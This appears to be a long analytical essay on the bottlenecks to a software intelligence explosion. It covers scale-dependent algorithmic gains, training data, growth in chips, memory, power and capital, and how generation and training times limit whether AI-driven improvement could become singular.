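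Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale, a better balance between model size and training data. Under a rule published in 2020, developers put most of any extra compute into making models larger. The 2022 Chinchilla research showed that they should increase size and data in equal proportion. The old rule did little harm at first, but became more wasteful as models grew. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the 2022 rule improves efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 for a training run of 10^20 calculations, 3.7 for 1.3 × 10^22 and 46 for 10^25.

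They then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, their figure for 2023 training budgets. Because the gains multiply together, the table gives each one's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
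| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. With a budget of only 10^16 calculations, all the progress in algorithms might have brought a gain of about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have brought in ten years.

Much of the measured progress may therefore come from applying old discoveries at larger scales. If a laboratory trained larger models every year but never changed today's Transformer design, its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the design's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. The same algorithms would show a constant twofold advantage over a Transformer that lacks only mixture-of-experts.

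The main weakness of this work is how far it extrapolates. The final experiments took three days on eight processors, and the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 calculations, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 compute budget. If the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485× to 35,860×, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also put far less effort into finding the best way to scale LSTMs than Transformers, so the experiments may understate what LSTMs can do. The experiments also don't cover reasoning models or other innovations since 2023.

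But the 88% could be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with higher estimates, one of 7× for training runs of 10^22 calculations and one of 20× for runs of 10^20. The studies disagree on the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute.

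### How scale dependence lowers r

Estimates of r rise with the measured growth of efficiency. If rising compute produced part of that growth, the estimates are too high for a world where training compute stays constant.

Forethought roughly estimates how much fixed training compute would slow efficiency gains, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that extended to 2025. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If training compute had stayed at 10^18 calculations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models is about 1.9. Reducing it in the same proportion gives 1.9 × 7/13, or about 1.0, the threshold for acceleration.

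Even the 13-month doubling time may be too optimistic, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the one-time switch to the Transformer. A laboratory would need another discovery of similar importance to keep up that pace.

Another correction raises r. Several existing estimates assume that efficiency triples each year. If Ho's guess of tenfold is closer to the truth, the growth rate of efficiency is about 2.1 times as high (ln 10/ln 3). An r of 1.9 would then become about 4 before the correction for scale and 2.1 after it, well above the threshold. This assumes that the additional progress depends on scale to the same degree, which no one has shown.

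After considering both corrections, Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is possible but less likely than the earlier estimates suggested. Ho puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

### When better algorithms add nothing

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. While A is below T, capability is A · T, as in the usual model. Once A exceeds T, capability is T², and better algorithms no longer raise it.

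| Quality of algorithms, A | Training compute, T | Capability, C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose AI researchers raise A from 100 to 1,000 while T stays at 100. The models they train are no more capable than before, so the AI research workforce stops improving and the feedback ends. Once T starts growing, the discoveries make capability quadruple each time T doubles, until T catches up with A. A plateau of this kind could therefore end in a sudden jump when new chips arrive.

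The example also shows how the usual measure of efficiency can mislead. Whenever A is above T, dividing C by T gives T, so an analyst would conclude that algorithms were improving exactly as fast as compute was growing, even if no one had discovered anything for years.

Real algorithms are less extreme, since the Transformer saved compute even in the smallest comparisons. T can also keep growing for a while after the stock of chips stops growing. In 2024, OpenAI could have made its final training runs up to ten times larger by giving up all its other research and development, including experiments.

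### Would researchers find other methods?

Cunningham and colleagues counter their own example by suggesting that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scales because compute was growing. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that would help only if that growth stopped. With a fixed compute budget, people or AI systems might learn to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

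People have deliberately sped up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. METR interviewed contributors and estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about $2,500 of human labour. An AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. So far, the evidence that AI could keep finding such improvements is weaker than the evidence that people can.

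History also counts against the reply. Academic and other small laboratories have always had limited compute, so they had reason to look for methods that work at small scales, but the known gains at those scales total less than 100×. Ho suspects that large gains without more compute are hard to find, because otherwise someone would have found them already. Millions of AI researchers could search much more thoroughly, but there may not be much to find.

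Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If some algorithms become useful only above a certain scale, a company whose training runs stopped growing at 10^32 calculations might have many unexplored methods that do not work at today's 10^26 or 10^27. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve at that scale, and could overstate or understate it.

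Larger training runs also make good ideas easier to recognise. At 2026 budgets, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, but in a small test, differences in tuning could hide a modest advantage. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that looked good in small models but not in large ones. Methods can also fail in small models but work in large ones. For example, training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been wasted effort. A lab with constant training compute might therefore overlook the methods that would help most once its compute could grow again.

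### Better data as a rival explanation

Most estimates of algorithmic progress also count improvements in training data. In 2025, Beren Millidge argued that these improvements account for most of the progress. Language models once learned from largely unedited web pages. Developers now filter the text, choose the mixture of sources and add material generated by other models to teach particular skills. They also buy data from suppliers such as Surge AI, which had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025. Epoch AI puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions.

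Distillation can save a lot of training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with only 3% of its training compute. But that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. When analysts count only the smaller model's compute, some of the gain they measure comes from leaving out the larger model's.

Better data probably doesn't explain all of the progress. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of datasets. Its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset, but most older web datasets differed from one another by no more than a factor of three. Some gains from better data may also fade with scale. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps when compute is limited, but using all the data is best with enough compute.

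Ho thinks that data and scale dependence both matter, but isn't sure that together they account for the measured gains. Capabilities improved in the year before Ho's article although training compute grew little, which is some evidence for the role of data. This is the closest thing to evidence from a period of constant compute. But companies disclose little about how much compute they use after the main training run, so that compute could have grown substantially without outsiders knowing.

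If data drives much of the progress, a fixed stock of chips might be less of an obstacle, because AI could supply some of the data. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering data to bring only a one-time gain. They are more hopeful about reinforcement learning environments, which provide tasks with automatic feedback. Developers are only beginning to learn how to build these environments, and AI could help design them. That help may become essential because, as Chan and colleagues note, people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

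Compute limits apply to such data too. A model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds at the task, and Forethought cites evidence that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought therefore suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale, though no one has measured this cleanly. Generating millions of attempts also takes time on the same chips that run AI researchers and their experiments.

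### A test at constant compute

The 13-month doubling time comes from small experiments and is weak evidence about current training methods. Researchers could test progress more directly by taking complete training methods from 2022, 2024 and 2026 and using each to train models with 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 calculations. They would then swap the datasets between methods and repeat the runs, to separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. They would have to compare the models on practical tasks, because prediction error depends on the text a model is tested on.

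Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales because the historical estimates of r may need correcting for growth in training compute. If newer methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, that growth does not explain the efficiency gains, and the estimates of r need no correction for it. If the savings are much smaller in smaller runs, the estimates of r are too high for a world with constant training compute. Companies with frontier models could make these measurements most easily, since the necessary methods and data are largely secret.

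This test would still measure methods that researchers developed while compute was growing. A laboratory could test whether they would discover different methods under a fixed limit by giving several teams of people or AI agents a constant training budget for a year and rewarding only improvements within that budget. If each doubling of efficiency took much longer than the last even as the supply of AI labour grew, looking for different methods would not be enough to sustain progress.

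## How fast chips, memory and electricity can grow

AI companies are adding chips quickly, which allows more experiments and larger training runs. The longer this growth lasts, the less an acceleration in AI progress depends on software alone.

### The present pace

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. That average includes an exceptional surge in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months by Epoch AI's count. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. It may already be close to that rate, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

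Over that year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A laboratory's supply of AI researchers may therefore be growing faster than its ability to test their ideas.

The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, within a range of four- to sixfold given by Epoch AI. Companies have disclosed little about their most recent models.

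Spending has grown more slowly than computing power, because chips keep improving. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $224 billion on capital investments in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Earlier in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that by late October their forecasts totaled $720 billion to $740 billion.

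| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5 months |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | 4× | 6 months |
| World stock of AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Capital spending of the four companies, 2024–2026 | 1.8× | 14 months |

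In September 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which could supply its computing hardware with about 946 megawatts (MW) of power. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

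### Money, better chips and longer training runs

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the total performance of leading AI supercomputers rose about 2.6-fold each year, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold. Hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year, so a dollar bought about 35% more computing power each year.

Training compute grew almost twice as fast as these machines. The rest of its growth must have come from longer training runs, from giving each run a larger share of the available chips, and from using the chips more efficiently. Multiplying the three factors gives the total:

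1.9 (more money) × 1.35 (more computing power per dollar) × 1.95 (longer runs and other changes) ≈ 5

This split is rough. The two datasets cover different machines and years, and the last factor is simply what the other two leave unexplained.

Longer runs will be the first of these sources to give out. Suppose a laboratory wants the best possible model by a certain date and cannot change its chips or methods once training begins. An earlier start allows a longer run but commits the laboratory to older technology. If the effective compute available to it grows at a continuous rate g, then a run of D years achieves a result proportional to

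D · e^(−gD)

This is largest when D = 1/g. If leading machines improve 2.6-fold a year and algorithms threefold, g is ln(7.8), or about 2.05, and the best training length is about six months. Training a leading model already takes about three months, so that length could double only once more. A laboratory could gain a little more by adding chips or changing methods partway through a run. It could also move compute from experiments to final runs, but only once, and its research would suffer.

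Better chips can contribute for longer, because chip efficiency is still short of its physical limits. But computing power per dollar grows only 35% a year, so it takes more than two years to double. Once training runs stop getting longer, keeping up rapid growth in compute depends mainly on spending more.

If training compute grows more slowly, laboratories will reach a given scale of training run years later. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that a run of 2 × 10^29 calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The largest run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 calculations, or 1/400 as many. A 400-fold increase from there would take 3.7 years at fivefold annual growth, arriving in 2029, and 6.5 years at 2.5-fold growth, arriving around the start of 2032.

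### Processors, packaging and memory

The parts of an AI chip come from different production lines. Factories such as TSMC's make the processors. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy. Manufacturers then mount the processors and memory close together on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging.

A given design needs these parts in fixed proportions, so the scarcest one limits how many chips can be finished. If factories can make 60% more processors next year but only 30% more memory, they can complete only 30% more chips of the same design. Chip designers could use less memory per chip, but that would slow work that depends on memory. Memory makers could also divert production from phones and personal computers, which would help until AI was taking most of the output.

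The memory shortage looks more persistent. SK Hynix, one of the main producers of high-bandwidth memory, expects it to last through 2030. SK Hynix benefits when customers believe this, because they will sign longer contracts at higher prices. Memory output may also still be growing fast, since a shortage means only that buyers want more than producers can supply.

Some chip suppliers have expanded very quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom increased its shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, by about 65%, to roughly 800,000. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power it shipped doubled, because it was also moving to more powerful versions. But one company can grow partly by winning factory capacity from its competitors, so the industry's 2.5-fold annual growth in sales is a better measure of how fast the whole supply chain can expand.

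Prices also suggest that supply is tight. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI links to the rapid expansion of OpenAI and Anthropic. A new chip factory takes years to build, so factories already under construction will largely determine output until about 2028. AI-run factories could later shorten the delay, but not in time to relieve the present shortage.

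### Electricity, and somewhere to use it

At the end of 2025, AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts (GW), according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is about what New York State uses at its peak.

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW. It projects about 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, an average of 108 GW, which implies growth of about 14% a year. AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if AI kept the same share of data-centre electricity, its computing power could grow about 60% a year.

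For computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, AI's power capacity would have to grow about 1.8-fold:

| End of year | AI power capacity needed |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 GW |
| 2026 | 54 GW |
| 2027 | 96 GW |
| 2028 | 171 GW |
| 2030 | about 550 GW |

By the end of 2028, AI would need more capacity than the International Energy Agency expects all data centres to use on average in 2030. AI's needs would also exceed the 156 GW of total data-centre demand that the consulting firm McKinsey has projected for 2030, a figure cited by The Information. The gap is too large to be explained by data centres running below full capacity some of the time. Either growth in computing power slows within a few years or these forecasts are much too low.

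A single site shows how quickly the demand would grow. If Colossus 2 had successors that doubled in power every year, then after four years the largest site would need

946 MW × 2⁴ ≈ 15,100 MW

or about 15 GW for the computing hardware alone. With another 20% for cooling and other equipment, it would need about 18 GW, three-fifths of New York State's peak. The world's largest power station, China's Three Gorges Dam, has a capacity of 22.5 GW but produces only about half of that on average.

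The site would also be expensive to build. Epoch AI (2026) puts the cost of the completed Colossus 2 at $58 billion for 1,531 MW, or $38 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given a figure of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. At these prices, a 15 GW site would cost between $570 billion and $760 billion, roughly as much as the four largest companies plan to invest in everything in 2026.

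The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Yearly doubling from Colossus 2 would require about 3,100 MW by then. But a larger site could still be built in time, because Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction and, according to its *AI data centers*, companies can turn empty land into a working data centre in less than two years.

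Training can also take place in several locations at once. Epoch AI has described how a company could spread a 10 GW training run over a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts first. If they can divide the work this way, the total power supply matters more than how much any single place can provide.

Epoch AI argues that power is less of a bottleneck than many people think. One reason to agree is that electricity costs little compared with the chips. At $100 per megawatt-hour, a data centre with 1 GW of computing hardware would spend about $1 billion a year on electricity, including cooling, while building it costs $35 billion or more. A company short of power can therefore afford to pay twice the usual price, and can build its own power plant instead of waiting for a grid connection. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers*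 (2026) reports that the largest data centres proposed in the first half of 2026 still relied entirely on off-grid power.

However, money cannot remove every delay, because a developer still needs land, permits, generating equipment and a fuel supply. Anthropic has rented capacity at five sites from developers who already controlled suitable land and power, so that construction could proceed at all five at once. This approach works only while such sites remain available.

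Local opposition has also cancelled or paused data-centre projects. An on-site power plant avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it can give neighbours more to object to. If one town rejects a project, the developer can build elsewhere after some delay. If many places refused, or a national government restricted construction, cheaper chips and higher revenue would not solve the problem.

### Can spending outgrow the economy?

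Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI also estimates that US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its previous share.

These shares are still modest, but they cannot keep rising at the present rate for long. Suppose AI spending starts at 1% of world output and grows 70% a year, while the world economy grows 5% a year in money terms. The share then multiplies by 1.7/1.05, or about 1.62, every year:

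| Years from now | AI spending as a share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 6.9% |
| 6 | 18% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 10 | 124% |

The world invests about a quarter of its output, including in homes, roads and factories. In less than seven years, AI would need all of that investment. Long before then, interest rates would rise and other industries would compete for the same workers and materials.

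Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and economic growth as possible constraints on future compute. Ord expects compute growth to slow appreciably from 2027. He thinks some of the past growth came from one-time sources, such as switching existing chip production to AI, and that once these are used up, making more chips will require more factories.

The leading laboratories can postpone the slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% after five years. Their growth would then have to slow to the industry's rate. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales suggest, they would have no share left to gain after about three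 and a half years.

To continue quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. The size of the economy therefore doesn't rule out that AI will expand its own hardware, as some people expect, but it does limit how long hardware can keep growing at its recent pace before AI has to do so.

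### The reply from revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the economy. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic to test whether a shortage of money is limiting growth in compute.

Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in infrastructure when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since provided nearly that much in loans. They committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. A large portion of that $30 billion carries 5.75% interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion, which Broadcom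 does not protect, carries 8.5%. Other investors lent about $15.2 billion for the data centres, with some support from Google.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Lenders were willing to rely on revenue that did not yet exist, and Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW of computing capacity by 2028. The Information instead calls capital the primary bottleneck, because data centres are expensive and take years to finance and build.

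The largest technology companies are now running out of spare cash. Between 2023 and early 2026, five of them increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. After the results were published, the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value.

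Spending can continue because all five companies remain profitable and can borrow. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre operators to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. But growth now depends more on whether lenders and shareholders believe that AI will earn the money back.

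Anthropic's experience supports the claim that investors will fund several more years of growth if revenue keeps rising. It does not show that spending can outgrow the economy indefinitely, because revenue comes from that same economy. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year, as it did in 2025, it would exceed the world's current annual output in about three and a half years.

### Which limits come first

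For the next two years, the main limits are physical supplies that take time to expand, especially memory, advanced packaging and data centres with power. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Chip sales are still rising, so these shortages are slowing the growth of compute but not stopping it.

| When the limit binds | Limit | What could loosen it |
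|---|---|---|
| Within two years | Memory and packaging | New production lines, designs that need less memory |
| Within two years | Sites with power and permits | On-site generation, spreading work over more sites |
| Within two years | Longer training runs | Changing chips or methods during a run |
| Within ten years | Spending relative to the economy | Faster economic growth from AI |
| Within ten years | Chip factories and power generation | Sustained investment, automated construction |
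| Later | Physical limits on chip efficiency | Different kinds of computer |

The order in which these limits take effect could change. If AI revenue fell, money would become the first limit, even if chips were plentiful. Widespread local opposition could make sites the first limit. The limits that apply within ten years also depend on one another, since an economy that AI had made much larger could pay for more factories and power stations.

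### What happens when spending stops growing

Total computing power would keep increasing for years even if companies held their spending constant, because they would still be adding new and better chips to the ones they had. The following example assumes that the stock of computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, spending then stays constant, computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year, and no chips wear out.

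| Years after spending levels off | Total computing power | Growth during that year | Total if earlier growth had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2.5× |
| 2 | 3.4× | 1.7× | 6.3× |
| 3 | 5.2× | 1.5× | 16× |
| 5 | 10× | 1.4× | 98× |

In the first year, computing power grows almost as fast as before. After five years, the world has ten times as much computing power as at the start, but only a tenth of what the earlier trend would have produced. Growth gradually falls towards 30% a year, and it falls faster if companies must spend part of their budgets replacing old chips.

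Software progress may also slow down. With r = 0.5, for example, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows only as fast as compute. If growth in compute fell from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year, growth in effective compute would therefore fall from 6.3-fold to about 1.7-fold. If r is above 1 and experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, software progress could keep accelerating even as hardware progress slowed.

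## How long one round of improvement takes, and whether growth could be singular

Even if software kept accelerating while hardware growth slowed, laboratories would need time to turn each discovery into a better model. The research equation omits this delay, so every gain in algorithmic efficiency speeds up research at once. Ord shows that the delay largely determines whether growth can be singular, meaning that it approaches infinity at a finite date.

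### Growth between exponential and singular

In the simple model of automated research, dA/dt = kA^p, every p above 1 produces a singularity. Ord considers a more general rule:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f can be any function that stays positive. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times for all the gains still to come gives the time from the starting level, A₀, to infinity:

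t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular exactly when this total is finite. If f(A) = A², the time to reach level A is 1/A₀ − 1/A, which stays below 1/A₀ however high A goes. If f(A) = A, growth is exponential and the time to reach level A is ln(A/A₀), which has no upper limit.

The function f(A) = A · ln A lies between these cases. The growth rate is ln A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time to reach level A is ln(ln A) − ln(ln A₀), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so A never becomes infinite.

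The table compares three curves that start at A = 10 with the same growth rate. That rate makes the logarithm of A double every year on the A · ln A curve.

| Level of A | Years, exponential growth | Years, f proportional to A · ln A | Years, f proportional to A^1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10^4 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10^8 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10^16 | 21.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 10^1024 | 1,476 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
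| Infinity | never | never | 3.1 |

In a power-law model, all growth faster than exponential is singular, so the model cannot represent the A · ln A curve, which grows faster than exponentially but is not singular. For the first thousandfold increase, that curve is ahead of the singular one. When A reaches 10^4, both are growing about four times as fast as they did at the start, and the difference between them would be too small to detect with noisy measurements. Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because the condition for one depends on f at every level of A.

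He thinks A · ln A growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results. But only a narrow range of functions gives growth that is faster than exponential without being singular. Raising ln A to the power 1.01 is enough to make growth singular, while duplicated effort or ideas getting harder to find could easily slow it to exponential or less.

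The choice of scale matters less here than it did for the chess ratings in the first section. Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but if a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, so does its logarithm.

Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system makes ten mistakes per thousand hours of work, and this number falls by one each month. The average time between mistakes is 100 hours at the start, 200 after five months and 1,000 after nine. After ten months it is infinite, because the system no longer makes mistakes on that kind of work. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but other systems could still be far more capable.

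### Improvement comes in rounds

All these curves represent improvement as continuous, but real feedback loops work in steps. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker thirty metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but a step in AI development can last months. Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics.

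Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. After 15 months, capability has risen by a factor of

2 × 4 × 8 × 16 × 32 = 32,768

If the pattern continues, the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. It is three months in the first generation and 18 days in the fifth. There is still no singularity, because only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date, and each multiplies capability by a finite amount.

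Now suppose the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months

Infinitely many generations fit into those six months. Growth is then singular even if each generation adds only one unit of capability.

| Generations completed | Months, if each takes 3 months | Capability, with growing multipliers | Months, if each takes half as long as the last | Capability, adding 1 each time |
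|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 32,768 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 10 | 30 | about 4 × 10^16 | 5.99 | 11 |
| 20 | 60 | about 2 × 10^63 | 5.99999 | 21 |

The second process seems to make little progress for almost all of the six months, but its twentieth generation lasts only 15 seconds, and later generations soon pass too quickly to count.

Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability has no upper bound.

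For growth to be singular, generation times must shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If the nth generation takes 3/n months, generation times approach zero but their total grows without limit, reaching 22 months after a thousand generations and 43 months after a million. If the nth generation takes 3/n^1.01 months, the total is finite, at about 25 years.

### What a minimum generation time does

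Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they cannot, growth that happens in rounds can be faster than exponential but not singular.

The first section's accelerating case, where each doubling takes 80% as long as the last and A becomes infinite after 60 months, shows the effect. Suppose each doubling is one generation, and no generation can be shorter than a fixed minimum:

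| Shortest possible generation | Acceleration ends after | Increase in A by month 60 | Growth per year from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | never | infinite | none to measure |
| 1 month | 56 months | 65,536× | 4,096× |
| 3 months | 47 months | 2,048× | 16× |

A minimum generation time rules out the singularity, but growth still becomes far faster than the twofold increase of the first year. Ord considers it quite plausible that AI would shorten the generation time until it reached machine speed, and that growth would then be exponential at this faster rate before eventually levelling off.

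### Training runs

Chan and colleagues say training runs, which can take three months or more, are probably the most important slow step in AI research, but that there is no direct evidence of how much such steps would hold progress back. Suppose a generation takes two months of experiments and three months of training. If AI made the experiments instantaneous, it would still take three months, and progress would be only about 1.7 times faster.

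So far, training runs have been getting longer. In July 2025, Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that their training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. Since 2018, longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute.

Epoch AI also estimated that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. If the trend at the time continued, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

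The formula in the previous section gave a best length of about six months because it counted growth in the number of chips. Epoch AI leaves that growth out, since laboratories can add chips during a run. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and computing power per dollar 1.35-fold, so the best length is

1/ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Under the same formula, faster progress favours shorter runs. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about a month. But a shorter run on the same chips uses less training compute, so training an equally capable model in a third of the time requires algorithms that are three times as efficient.

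### The cost of retraining

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow an acceleration. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, the pace of software progress doubles after every five doublings of software efficiency. With retraining, a laboratory must also halve its training time to double the speed of the whole cycle. It can use one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

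Retraining causes a proportionally larger delay when progress would otherwise accelerate faster. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace of progress doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software and becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. Adding one doubling for retraining lengthens the 17 months to about 23. In an extreme case where one doubling of software is enough to double the pace, retraining raises the number of doublings needed to two.

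These estimates assume that training times have been falling gradually. Forethought also models a sudden start, in which AI takes over all research while software is already improving about ten times as fast as it does today. The table shows how long growth takes to become infinite in the model.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
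|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

A 100-day training run makes the explosion take more than three times as long, partly because retraining uses compute that would otherwise go to research. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs are already much shorter by then or labs find large gains that don't require retraining.

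Growth in the model still reaches infinity because training time has no minimum. In the model, laboratories can apply each new method immediately to a run already in progress. The comparison is therefore more informative about the delay from retraining than about where growth would end. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that further improvements cannot lower, which would remove the singularity.

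### Work that has to happen in order

Adding chips cannot shorten training or experiments indefinitely, because some calculations need the results of earlier ones. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but finishing each one sooner requires faster chips or other technical advances.

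The usual research equation accounts for duplicated effort through λ, but it sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress a thousand times faster, and adding more researchers speeds it up further. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually several times.

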